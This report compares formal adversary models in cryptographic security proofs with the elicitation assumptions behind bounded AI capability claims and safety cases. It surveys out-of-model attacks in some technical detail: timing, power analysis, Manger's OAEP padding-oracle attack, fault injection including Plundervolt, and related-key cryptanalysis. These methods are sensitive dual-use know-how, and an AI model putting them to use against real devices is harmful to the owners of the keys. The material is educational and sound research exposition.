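# Attacks outside the formal adversary model and the fragility of bounded AI capability claims

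## What do a security proof and a bounded AI capability claim each promise?

A security proof in cryptography is a theorem about a defined attacker. The designers first specify what the attacker may see, what it may ask, how long it may compute and what counts as a break. The theorem then bounds how often any attacker within those terms can succeed. Such proofs go back to the 1980s, and attackers have broken many schemes that had one. Often the theorem was correct, but the attacker did something the definition had left out, such as measuring how long the machine took to run.

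Claims about what an AI model cannot do have a similar form. Testers give a model a set of tasks, with certain prompts, tools and a computing budget. When the model fails, its developer (or a government, or a journal article) concludes that it lacks the ability. But the test did not cover people who have better tools or more money, or who are free to train the model further. How similar the two kinds of claim are depends on what each covers. The cryptographic claim is easier to write out because cryptographers routinely do so.

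### The security game

Early designers of cryptographic algorithms argued informally that their algorithms were secure, and people trusted an algorithm until somebody found an attack. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe this as a time with no rigorous way to measure security. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali changed this with a model that, according to *Formalization of security* (2026), underlies nearly all modern proofs. In their model, the attacker is a program that may make random choices. A second program, the game, runs the scheme, responds to the attacker's queries and determines whether the attacker has won.

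Block ciphers are the standard first example. A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block of data of fixed length (128 bits in AES, a widely used cipher) into another block of the same length, and anyone with the key can reverse the step. In the textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bellare and Rogaway picture an attacker alone in a room with a terminal, typing in blocks and getting blocks back. Before the session began, somebody chose between two worlds. In the "real" world, the computer outside the room runs the cipher under a random key. In the "random" world, it answers each new input with a fresh random block and repeats its earlier answer when an input is repeated. The attacker knows the cipher's full design but not the key. After some number of inputs, the attacker has to output 1 for "real" or 0 for "random".

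The computer at the other end of the line is an oracle: a black box that answers the permitted queries and reveals nothing else. The attacker's score is its advantage,

advantage = Pr[it outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[it outputs 1 in the random world].

An attacker that flips a coin has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. The attacker is limited to a running time t and a number of queries q. The definition is strong because the attacker may use any method within those limits, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Bellare and Rogaway informally call a cipher "secure" if the advantage is low for every attacker with practical resources, but they set no formal threshold. They add that all modern systems are breakable in principle, given enough time.

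Different schemes need different games. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes the game for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. A challenger generates the keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The definition requires the attacker's advantage over random guessing to shrink towards zero as the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

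The choice of what counts as winning matters as much as the limits do. Bellare and Rogaway show this with a cipher that encrypts nothing and returns every block unchanged. If winning means finding the key, this cipher counts as highly secure because its outputs carry no information about the k-bit key. The attacker's chance is still 2⁻ᵏ after any number of queries and any amount of computing. But in the game with two worlds, the attacker can expose the cipher with a single query.

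The formal adversary model is the written definition of what an attacker may see, ask, alter and compute, and of what counts as success. It consists of the goal, oracles, limits and winning condition.

### What a reduction adds

The adversary model is one part of a larger package. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a survey of their fifteen years of criticism of such proofs, list four components:

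1. A precise description of the protocol, including how the parties choose parameters and keys and what they check.
2. Definitions of the adversary's goal, its ways of interacting with the protocol and its computing power.
3. Explicit assumptions, for instance that factoring large integers is hard.
4. A proof that an adversary who reaches the goal would make one of the assumptions false.

The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a solver for the supposedly hard problem. Bellare and Rogaway's first example assumes a program B that can recover a cipher's key after q queries. A second program, A, plays the game with two worlds and runs B inside itself. Whenever B makes a query, A passes it to its own oracle and returns the reply. When B produces a key, A queries the oracle on one more block, which B never queried, and checks whether the cipher under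 B's key gives the same answer. If so, A outputs 1.

In the real world, B works under exactly the conditions it expects, so A outputs 1 at least as often as B finds the key. In the random world, the answer to the extra question is a fresh random block, and it matches by luck with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ if blocks have 128 bits. Subtracting one from the other gives

(B's chance of finding the key) ≤ (A's advantage) + 2⁻¹²⁸,

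and A costs only one query and one run of the cipher more than B. So if no practical program can tell the cipher from a random function, no practical program can recover its key either.

The guarantee depends on that "if", and nobody has proved that AES passes the test. Bellare and Rogaway conjecture that the best attack on AES as a function is no better than trying keys one by one or waiting for two outputs to match. They also note that cryptanalysts have put little effort into attacks that distinguish a cipher from random without recovering its key. Instead of trusting a new scheme directly, a reduction lets us rely on an assumption that, with luck, people have studied for longer.

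### One bound, worked through

Many proofs treat a block cipher as a random function because this simplifies the algebra. Unlike a random function, a cipher must be reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output. For an ideal cipher, whose outputs are random except that they never repeat, this is the only difference, and an attacker can notice it only if a repeat appears.

The chance of that is easy to bound. With n-bit blocks there are 2ⁿ possible outputs. At the first query there is nothing to repeat. At the second there is one earlier output to hit, with probability 1/2ⁿ, at the third at most two, and so on up to q − 1. Adding these up gives

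(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (q − 1)) / 2ⁿ = q(q − 1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

Bellare and Rogaway prove that no attacker with q queries can tell the two apart with a larger advantage than this, however long it computes.

With 128-bit blocks, the bound is q(q − 1)/2¹²⁹. If the attacker makes q = 2⁴⁰ queries (about 1.1 trillion, or 17.6 terabytes of data), the bound is about 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁹, or one chance in 560 trillion. The bound is much weaker for shorter blocks. For DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, it reaches one half at 2³² queries, or about 34 gigabytes. The bound for a real cipher must also include the attacker's advantage in telling that cipher from an ideal one, which is only conjectured to be small. If that conjecture holds for AES, the total is still tiny for any attacker with realistic computing power.

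Two devices can run the same cipher under the same key but differ in timing. One takes equally long over every block, while the other takes slightly longer whenever certain bits of the key are 1. Their outputs are identical, so an attacker in the game gets the same answers from both and has the same advantage of 2⁻⁴⁹. Outside the game, an attacker who times the second device may be able to work out the key. Researchers have carried out timing attacks on real systems.

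The limit t does not help, because it is a limit on the attacker's computation. Bellare and Rogaway count the time the oracle takes to compute its answers toward t, but the attacker never receives a measurement of that time. For the uneven device, the figure 2⁻⁴⁹ is therefore correct, but neither it nor a smaller figure has any bearing on whether the key is safe.

### The same list for an AI model

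With AI models, the counterpart of the attacker's resources is elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, lists techniques for this. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Several of these techniques raise test-time compute, the computation used while the model works on the task.

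Without these details, readers cannot tell which systems a result applies to. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. They audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate large language models (AI models that read and write text) and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. Of the papers whose full text they could search, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. They describe an invented but typical case in which a study tests a small, cheap model with no tools, web search or reasoning mode, and the headline is that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. They did not rerun any of the tests, so the audit does not show that such conclusions are wrong, and a stronger model with better tools might also have failed.

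Their remedy is a thirteen-item checklist for authors that includes the exact model version, the means of access, the date, the tools, the scaffold and the amount of reasoning the model may do. Since they wrote it for academic papers about ready-made models, none of its headings covers further training or the user's skill. Both are essential for questions of safety. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject (which affects both their prompts and their ability to judge the answers) and the amount of computing they can pay for.

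Together, these form an elicitation model, the assumptions an evaluation makes about who will use or modify an AI model, and with what access, skill, tools and budget. A bounded capability claim is a claim that a model does not exceed some level of performance under a stated elicitation model. It corresponds roughly to a security proof, as follows.

| | Security proof | Bounded capability claim |
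|---|---|---|
| Object | Protocol description | Model version and date |
| Access | Oracles, with at most q queries | Chat window, programming interface or downloaded parameters |
| Means | Any method within running time t | Tools, scaffold, test-time compute, further training |
| Attacker | Any program within the limits | A user of stated skill |
| Success | Winning condition and advantage | Task set and level of performance |
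| Support | An assumption and a reduction | Test results and an argument that the tasks are the right ones |

The match is loosest in the last two rows. In cryptography, a program can check whether the attacker has met the winning condition. Villa and colleagues have tried to apply security games to AI systems. Their attacker can see the model or tamper with its prompts and training data, so they need a test for whether the resulting answer is acceptable. They concede that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer for a general-purpose system, so they assume that such a test exists. Their game concerns resistance to manipulation and puts no bound on what a model can do. The support for the two kinds of claim also differs. A reduction covers every program within the limits, including those nobody has written, whereas an evaluation covers only the attempts that the testers made, and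 the failure of those attempts doesn't show that others would fail.

AI safety arguments differ a good deal in how much of the table they fill in. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This claim has no elicitation model. The supporting statement beside it is much narrower. It covers a model trained to refuse harmful requests "across tested scenarios", and concerns what the model declines to do more than what it can do.

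*Safety Cases* (2024) starts with a claim almost as broad, the inability argument, which holds that a system is too weak to cause a given harm even with every restriction removed. But the conditions it attaches limit that claim. A red team (testers who play the attacker) has to find the harmful strategies about as well as real users would. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are easier or safer substitutes for the harmful ones, and the system has to fail them even after being trained to pass them. That training has to reliably bring out the ability, and the system has to keep failing for as long as it is in use.

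The most explicit of these documents is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks. It starts by specifying a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Because the choice of attacker is explicit, readers can see it and disagree with it.

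### Three ways to fail

A security claim can fail because an assumption is false. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme whose security rested on the difficulty of solving certain systems of equations. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that breaking it should take at least around 2⁸⁰ steps. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one proposed set of parameters and in 30 minutes for another. The corresponding mistake in an AI evaluation would be to use a proxy task that is harder than the harm it stands for, so that a model could fail the task and still be able to do the harm.

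A security proof can also be faulty. Hugo Krawczyk designed a variant of an older key agreement protocol and dropped one of its checks because his proof seemed to work without it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to the attack the check was meant to stop. *Formalization of security* recommends formal verification of such proofs, which would catch a bad step. The AI counterpart is a faulty test, such as one where a bug cuts off the instructions before they reach the model.

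Finally, a proof can be valid and its assumption true while its model of the attacker omits something real attackers can do. The usual definitions of security for shared-key encryption have the attacker submit a whole message and then receive the whole encrypted text. Joux, Martinet and Valette noticed, as Koblitz and Menezes report, that a smart card may return each encrypted block as soon as it is ready, so the attacker can use that block to choose the next one to submit. Cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, is insecure against an attacker who can do this, and so is at least one scheme that had a security proof. A formal check of that proof would not have revealed the problem, because the proof contained no error.

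These categories can overlap. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a key, and nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it on all Bluetooth implementations. In Lindell's version, the number that the user compares on the two screens depended on the whole value each device had sent, but on real devices it depended on only half of it. An attacker between the devices could alter the other half unnoticed, and a quarter of the time the devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. Koblitz and Menezes class this as a deficient description of the protocol, but it can equally count as an omitted power, because the attacker made a change that the screens would have revealed in Lindell's version but did not reveal on real devices.

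From here on, this report discusses attacks that use a power the adversary model omits, called out-of-model attacks. For a capability claim, the equivalent is a user with a tool, a scaffold, a budget or a training method that the elicitation model does not include. Whether anyone can recognise such a user depends on how much of the elicitation model the developer has written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework that ties elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind, and that lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), prompt optimisation and tools among its methods. The reviewers gave it 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the developer assumes those attackers have and how much computing it uses for fine-tuning. Unless the developer states the assumed resources, nobody outside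 the company can tell whether a well-funded group that gets more out of the AI model has refuted the claim or was never within its scope.

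## How did side channels break schemes with security proofs?

Side channels are the best-documented source of out-of-model attacks. The oracle in a security game takes an input and returns a mathematical value. A real device takes time and power to compute that value, gives off radiation and sound, and may return an error message if something goes wrong. Any such information beyond the intended output is a side channel. The usual games leave out side channels, which Brydon (2012) calls the black box assumption in *On the Security of Leakage Resilient Public Key Cryptography*.

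Intelligence agencies knew that this was false long before security games existed. During the Second World War, a researcher at Bell Telephone noticed that a cipher machine used by the US Army and Navy leaked its messages through electromagnetic radiation. This knowledge seems to have been lost after the war, but the CIA rediscovered the effect on the same machine in 1951, and the National Security Agency then found that all its cipher machines had the problem. In the 1950s British intelligence broke a Hagelin cipher machine by listening to its rotors. A former MI5 officer described such attacks in a bestseller in the 1980s, the decade in which Goldwasser and Micali introduced their model. But according to Brydon, the first paper on the subject in the cryptographic literature appeared only in 1996.

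### Timing a secret exponent

In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher looked at how long a computer takes to use a private key. RSA (a widely used public-key system) and Diffie-Hellman (a way for two parties to agree on a key) both raise a number to a secret power. A simple program for this goes through the bits of the secret exponent one by one, squaring at every step and doing an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. The time for each multiplication also varies a little with the numbers involved.

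An attacker who knows the inputs and the program can predict which operations would be slow if the next key bit were 1 and compare the prediction with the measured times. A right guess explains some of the variation in those times, and a wrong one adds to it. The attacker can therefore confirm the key in small pieces. With the software library that Kocher tested, the attacker needed only about four times as much computation as the victim, not counting work spent on wrong guesses.

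On a 120-MHz Pentium, one operation with a 256-bit exponent took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds, less than 0.06% of the total. Even so, with 250 timed operations, the right guess for a pair of bits scored better than a wrong one in 88.5% of trials, slightly above the 84% he had predicted statistically. The experiment tested only this step, under good measuring conditions, and he described his attacks on the signature standard DSS and on some faster versions of RSA as theoretical.

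Adding random delays is a poor defence against timing attacks because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, delays averaging several seconds raise that number from 1,000 to 10 million. He preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies its input by a secret random number before using the key and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which number the device is working on. Kocher noted that even blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

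### Reading the power supply

Three years later, in *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun measured the current that smart cards draw while encrypting with DES. DES scrambles each block in 16 rounds, and all 16 were visible in a single recording. On some devices, a closer look at the recording shows which instructions the chip is executing. If those instructions depend on the key, the attacker can learn bits of the key directly.

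Their main technique works even when no single recording shows anything useful. The chip draws slightly different amounts of current when handling a 0 than when handling a 1. By guessing six bits of the key, the attacker can predict one bit inside the computation and check this prediction against the average of many recordings. A correct guess leaves a spike, while the differences average out for a wrong guess because the prediction is unrelated to what the chip did. Six bits have only 64 possible values, so the attacker can test them all and move on to the next six, whereas searching through whole DES keys could mean testing up to 2⁵⁶.

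The spike from one bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point in the recording. It was clear after 1,000 recordings, and a refined version of the attack needed fewer than 15 on most smart cards. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400. Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products in their laboratory.

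They regarded the attack as cheap, easy to automate and possible with little knowledge of how the target works. Brydon is more cautious, because an attacker often has to get physically close to the device, and adapting an attack to a new target can take expert labour that costs far more than the equipment. These obstacles would not deter an intelligence agency or someone who already owns the smart card.

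*Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (journal version, 2000) introduced the term "side-channel cryptanalysis" and demonstrated attacks on three ciphers.

All of this work broke implementations and left RSA and DES as strong mathematically as before. It did not contradict a theorem, because neither algorithm has a proof of the kind described in the previous section. But a scheme with such a proof also needs a secret key, and the proof does not protect the key's owner once an attacker has worked out the key from the device's power consumption.

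### One bit about a failed decryption

RSA-OAEP is a better test of what a proof is worth, because it was chosen for its security against attackers who submit their own ciphertexts. RSA on its own is unsafe for encrypting messages, so programs first combine the message with padding, extra data in a fixed format. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages under the padding then in use by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts (for a 1024-bit key) and observing which ones it accepted as well formed. Version 2.0 of the PKCS #1 standard therefore introduced OAEP, a padding method that Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994. According to the standard, chosen-ciphertext attacks were ineffective against it.

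The game behind this claim is the two-message game for public-key encryption, except that the attacker also has a decryption oracle. As Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* describes it, the attacker may submit any ciphertext to the oracle except the target (the ciphertext whose message it has to guess), both before and after it receives the target. The oracle returns the message if the ciphertext is valid and otherwise rejects it.

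OAEP's original proof was incomplete. Shoup found that it did not cover an attacker who keeps using the oracle after receiving the target, and showed that no standard kind of reduction could fill the gap for OAEP in general. In *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2004, first presented in 2001), Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then used special properties of RSA to prove that OAEP combined with RSA is secure against such an attacker. Their proof treats the hash functions inside OAEP as perfectly random functions, a common simplification known as the random oracle model.

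The same year, Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* described an attack that the repaired theorem does not rule out. RSA decryption produces a large number, whose first byte is zero if the message is valid. A device that follows the standard first checks that the number is small enough for its first byte to be zero, then removes the padding and runs an integrity check. A ciphertext can fail either check, and in the game both failures produce the same answer, "Reject". If a real device lets the attacker tell the two failures apart, the attacker learns one extra bit, namely whether the hidden number was below a known threshold.

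That bit is valuable because anyone can alter an RSA ciphertext so that the hidden number is multiplied by a factor of their choice, without knowing the number. Learning whether the multiple falls below the threshold narrows down the original, and with well-chosen factors each answer cuts the remaining possibilities roughly in half. A 1024-bit key takes about a thousand halvings plus some preparatory queries, for a total of about 1,100 queries, and a 2048-bit key takes about 2,200. The attacker recovers the message (typically a key for the rest of the conversation) but not the private key. On a device that leaked this bit, the padding meant to stop Bleichenbacher's attack allowed one that needed about 900 times fewer queries.

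The standard warned implementers to use the same error message for both failures. Manger thought this was far too fragile. A misspelt word, a stray capital letter or a more detailed log entry would be enough to tell the failures apart. Identical messages could still arrive at different times, because the second failure happens after more computation, including a hash of accompanying data whose length the attacker can choose. If a device computed this hash at the point the standard suggested, the attacker could make the delay long enough to time with a wristwatch. The hash involves neither the private key nor the message, so even a careful programmer would have little reason to worry about when it runs.

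Manger argued that many implementations were likely to be vulnerable but did not demonstrate the attack on a named product. Vulnerable products later turned up, including a Python encryption library. GitLab's advisory *PyCryptodome and pycryptodomex side-channel leakage for OAEP decryption* lists a leak exploitable for Manger's attack in all versions of the library before 3.19.1.

### Why the proof could not cover the extra bit

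The reduction has to answer the attacker's decryption queries without the private key, so it records every hash value the attacker requests. If some combination of these values produces the submitted ciphertext, the reduction can recover the message. If none does, it returns "Reject". Rejecting is almost always correct, since someone who hasn't computed the hashes has almost no chance of producing a valid ciphertext.

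If the reduction also had to give the reason for each rejection, it would have to report whether the hidden number was below the threshold, which it cannot compute from its list of hashes. Manger's result means that any program able to determine this for arbitrary ciphertexts could be used to decrypt messages in about 1,100 calls. A reduction that could do it without the private key would therefore already have broken RSA.

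The number of queries was never the obstacle. Suppose an attacker makes d decryption queries and evaluates one of the hash functions h times. In Fujisaki and colleagues' bound, the allowance for wrong answers from the reduction is

(dh + d + h)/2ʳ + d/2ᶜ,

where r is the length of the random seed in the padding and c the length of the string that the integrity check looks for. With r and c both at 160 bits, 1,100 decryption queries and 2⁶⁰ hash evaluations, this comes to about 2⁻⁹⁰. The game can easily accommodate as many queries as Manger's attack needs. The difference is that a leaky device gives away more in each answer.

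Another weakness of the theorem is its inefficient reduction. Shoup considered reductions of this type too loose to establish anything meaningful about 1024-bit RSA. But Manger's attack doesn't exploit that looseness, and a tighter proof about the same game would not have prevented it.

So the repaired theorem is true and the implementation failed, but the implementers may not deserve all the blame. Manger put much of the blame on the design, which made a leak easy to introduce. Koblitz and Menezes classify the case as one of inadequate definitions. In *On Symmetric Encryption with Distinguishable Decryption Failures*, Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues make a similar diagnosis for shared-key encryption, where attackers had exploited distinguishable failures in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They accept that one can treat the problem as an implementation issue and keep the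 assumption that all failures look alike. But they think the history of attacks suggests that identical failures are hard to guarantee in practice and dangerous to assume.

Manger pointed out that the obvious repair, no longer checking the first byte, would undo the security proof, because someone might then be able to change that byte and obtain a different but still valid ciphertext. Later text of the standard keeps the check but moves it into the same step as the integrity check, with a single error for both. An entry in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records that a reader reported the check as missing and the verifier had to point out where it was.

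### Caches and speculation

Programmers' main defence against timing attacks is constant-time code, in which nothing that affects the running time depends on a secret. But it is hard to know what affects the running time. In *SoK*, a survey of constant-time programming, Brumley (2026) describes several written models of what a timing attacker can observe, and finds that attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the strict version.

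A model from 2004–2005 assumed that the attacker could see which instructions a program executed, and that each instruction took a fixed time. Under this model, a program could safely look up a table entry at a secret position. This was reasonable for simple smart cards, but ordinary processors have a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and a lookup is faster if the data are already there. Programs for AES often used such tables, and researchers including Daniel Bernstein showed that cache timing could reveal their keys. Colin Percival recovered a complete RSA private key by watching the cache from another program on the same processor. These attacks broke implementations running on particular hardware. They did not affect the conjecture about AES from the previous section, which concerns only the cipher's inputs and outputs. The model's designers had said that their timing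 assumption fails on some processors, partly because of caches.

The strict version of constant-time code therefore forbids secret-dependent memory addresses as well as secret-dependent branches (points where the program chooses between two paths). Intel wanted something faster, and in October 2005 it contributed a countermeasure against Percival's attack to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The new code allowed lookups at secret positions within one cache line, the block of memory that a cache loads at once. Nobody had yet published a way to tell such lookups apart, although Percival, Bernstein and others had warned against relying on this. The CacheBleed attack later distinguished them by using small delays that occur when two programs compete for the same part of the cache, and it recovered an RSA private key from Intel's code.

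Spectre and Meltdown, published in 2018, exploited flaws in the hardware itself. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and execute them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces can remain in the cache. A programmer can follow the rules about branches and memory addresses and still write code that leaks secrets, because the processor may briefly execute a sequence of instructions that the program would never have reached.

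After these attacks, OpenSSL put in writing which attackers it would treat as a security problem. Since 2019 its policy has excluded attacks that require running a program on the same physical machine, which rules out most cache attacks. The exclusion has led to disagreements, including one over CVE-2025-27587, in which OpenSSL's signing code leaked part of a secret number through its timing on PowerPC processors. MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of software flaws, listed the leak as a vulnerability. OpenSSL disputed the listing because the leak fell outside its policy, and it remains unclear how an attacker would separate the heavily overlapping timings.

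Timing attacks remain a threat even if the model includes only remote attackers, because measurements over a network have become much better. *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification* (Kario, 2026), written for an internet research group, reports that remote attackers can reliably detect differences of just a few clock cycles. Their success depends on how many measurements they can collect, which is also the reason Kocher gave against random delays. Kario counts 25 years of further side-channel attacks on RSA after the first papers, including attacks on implementations that used only one form of blinding. He recommends blinding both the input and the secret exponent, in addition to writing constant-time code.

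### The post-quantum standards

Side channels have also affected the newest public-key standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, are designed to resist quantum computers, and both come with reductions from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). ML-KEM grew out of an earlier design called Kyber. Many Kyber programs, including the designers' own reference implementation, divided a secret number by a small public constant. On many processors, how long a division takes depends on the numbers involved. Programmers expected the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, to replace the division with faster operations that take constant time. With some settings it did not, and the resulting timing leak became known as KyberSlash. Avoiding the division instruction fixes the leak, but Brumley reports that the same kind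 of flaw resurfaced in 2026 in a Rust implementation of ML-DSA.

A 2024 flaw called Clangover was harder to detect. The source code of the ML-KEM reference implementation chose between two values without a branch, but recent versions of the Clang compiler recognised the pattern and translated it into a branch that depended on the secret. Tools that check source code correctly passed the program, because the leak existed only in the compiled version. Some tools that translate compiled programs back into readable code also hid the branch. The developers of LLVM, which Clang is built on, have since added a way for programmers to mark code that must stay constant-time. It covers only certain patterns, and programmers have to remember to use it.

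Neither KyberSlash nor Clangover affects the security reductions for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which cover the algorithms rather than their implementations. KyberSlash resulted from the combination of program, compiler and processor. In Clangover, the compiler introduced the flaw into correctly written code.

Leaks can also occur before the cryptographic algorithm has started. Brumley examined how OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of the library, load private keys for elliptic-curve cryptography. The standard requires every such key to have a fixed length, but both libraries also accept shorter ones, and both leak information while loading them. BoringSSL's leak was several orders of magnitude stronger per observation than OpenSSL's, because its constant-time rules exempt variable-length inputs. This was despite BoringSSL having the stricter stated threat model, and despite its developers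 having rewritten another part of the key-loading code in 2017 to prevent a leak that nobody had yet published an attack on.

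## How did faults and related keys break sound designs?

The attackers in the previous section observed devices working as intended, but an attacker can also interfere. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs a computation and learns from the wrong output. In a related-key attack, the attacker sees a cipher's outputs under several keys that are related in a known way. The usual security games include neither attack, because their oracles always compute correctly and use a single random key.

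### One wrong signature

To sign a message with RSA, a device takes a number that represents the message, raises it to a secret power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number, N. N is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds them can work out the secret power. Most devices do the calculation separately for each prime, using smaller numbers, and then combine the results, which is about four times faster.

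Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (1997) that an error during this shortcut can reveal a secret prime. Suppose an error spoils the calculation for one prime but not the other. The resulting signature is wrong, but it still differs from the correct signature by a multiple of the prime whose calculation was correct. N is also a multiple of that prime. The largest common divisor of N and this difference is therefore one of the secret primes, and it is easy to find even when the numbers are huge.

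The attack works with any error that affects only one of the two calculations. Arjen Lenstra soon noticed that the attacker needs only the message and the wrong signature, not the correct one.

An expanded version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), by Boneh and colleagues, also covered devices that don't use the shortcut. To attack these devices, an attacker needs many more wrong signatures, around 1,000 for a 1024-bit key, each caused by a single flipped bit. The paper also describes similar attacks on two protocols that devices use to prove their identity. One attack needs about 10 faulty runs and the other about 10,000.

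This can happen without any tampering. One of their examples is a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates. If its computer makes a single rare error while signing, whoever receives the invalid certificate may be able to compute the company's private key. They stressed that the attacks were still theoretical. They also thought that causing useful errors in a smart card would probably cost more than it gained, since most cards had sensors to detect tampering.

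In the usual game for signatures, the attacker requests signatures on messages of its choice and wins by producing a valid signature on a new one. The signing oracle runs the signing algorithm without faults, so every signature the attacker receives is correct. Adding faulty signatures to the game would be hard because, as with OAEP, a reduction has to answer the attacker's queries without the private key. If it could produce a signature that was correct modulo one prime and wrong modulo the other, it could find the primes just as the attacker does, and would not need the attacker.

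Some signature schemes, including one that Bellare and Rogaway designed with a security proof, mix random data into every message before signing. These schemes avoid the attack because the attacker doesn't know the exact number the device signed. Boneh and colleagues left open whether another attack could break such a scheme from a single wrong signature.

### From theory to software

Biham and Shamir (1997) showed in *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems* that faults can also expose the keys of block ciphers, which have no secret primes. An error near the end of an encryption has little time to spread, so comparing the correct and faulty outputs rules out many values for the last part of the key. Their attack on DES used 200 encrypted blocks with one-bit errors. They also extended the method to ciphers whose design the attacker does not know.

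In *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, Anderson and Kuhn responded to the first announcement of this attack with an attack that needed fewer than ten blocks. More importantly, they assumed a type of fault that people had already caused in real smart cards. They considered both the DES and RSA attacks theoretical as first published, but said they could carry out the RSA attack in practice.

These attacks on cards required physical access, but Plundervolt, which Kit Murdock and colleagues published in 2019, needed only software. Intel processors let privileged programs adjust the chip's voltage. The researchers lowered it slightly at the right moment to cause wrong results inside SGX, a protected area of the processor, and used those results to recover RSA and AES keys. The attacker needs full control of the operating system, but SGX was supposed to protect secrets even from an attacker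 with that control. It encrypted the protected program's memory and checked it for changes, but did not check whether the processor had calculated correctly. Intel responded with an update that disables the voltage control.

### When one defence helps another attack

The simplest defence against faults is to verify each result before releasing it, which takes little computation for an RSA signature with a small public exponent. This doesn't work for the identification protocols, because the fault changes a stored number while the device is waiting for a message. The device then calculates correctly from the wrong number, so checking the calculation doesn't detect the error. Boneh and colleagues therefore recommended adding error-detection bits to the memory as well. They considered the self-tests listed in an existing US government standard for cryptographic hardware insufficient.

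Defences against different attacks can also interfere with each other. Koblitz and Menezes give dummy steps as an example. A simple RSA program does an extra multiplication for each 1 bit of the secret exponent. A common way to hide this is to do the multiplication for 0 bits too and discard the result, so that both kinds of bit look the same from outside.

An attacker who can cause a fault during a chosen multiplication can tell whether that multiplication was a dummy step. If the output is still correct, it was a dummy and the key bit is 0, and if the output is wrong, the multiplication was needed and the bit is 1. Checking the result before releasing it does not prevent this, because withholding a wrong answer still reveals that it was wrong. A designer who considered only timing would have good reason to add the dummy steps, but doing so would make the device easier to attack with faults.

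### Keys that are not independent

The usual security game has one random key because people are supposed to generate keys randomly and independently. If they do, an attacker who sees the cipher at work under one key learns nothing about another, and a proof for one key extends to many with a security loss that grows with the number of keys. But a programmer who needs a second key may add 1 to the first.

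Biham's *New Types of Cryptanalytic Attacks Using Related Keys*, presented in 1993, examined what an attacker could do with such keys. Each round of a block cipher uses a subkey, which a procedure called the key schedule derives from the main key. Biham noticed that some ciphers derive each subkey from the preceding ones by the same rule throughout. Shifting all the subkeys by one round then gives another valid series, which belongs to a different main key. An encryption under the second key can then repeat one under the first, offset by one round.

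The attacker knows how the two keys are related but not what they are, and can work out both by finding a repeat among the outputs. For the cipher LOKI89, the attack took 65,536 chosen messages under each key and a few seconds on a personal computer. Adding more rounds would not have helped, because the shifted series of round keys match however long they are. DES was safe from this attack because its key schedule shifts by different amounts in different rounds. Biham pointed out that DES would have been vulnerable if its designers had used two-bit shifts throughout. Lars Knudsen found the basic idea independently.

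The same regularity was much less helpful to attackers who saw messages encrypted under only one key. It made the best chosen-message attack on LOKI89 almost three times faster, reducing the work to about 1.5 × 2⁵⁴ trial encryptions.

A few years later, Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner extended the approach in *Key-Schedule Cryptanalysis of IDEA, G-DES, GOST, SAFER, and Triple-DES* (1996). Their attacker chooses small differences in both the messages and the keys so that they interact predictably inside the cipher. The Russian cipher GOST resisted Biham's shifted keys but had weaknesses against these differences. Triple-DES applies DES three times with three separate keys, but a related-key attack could break it with roughly as much work as searching for a single DES key.

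### Which relations can a cipher resist?

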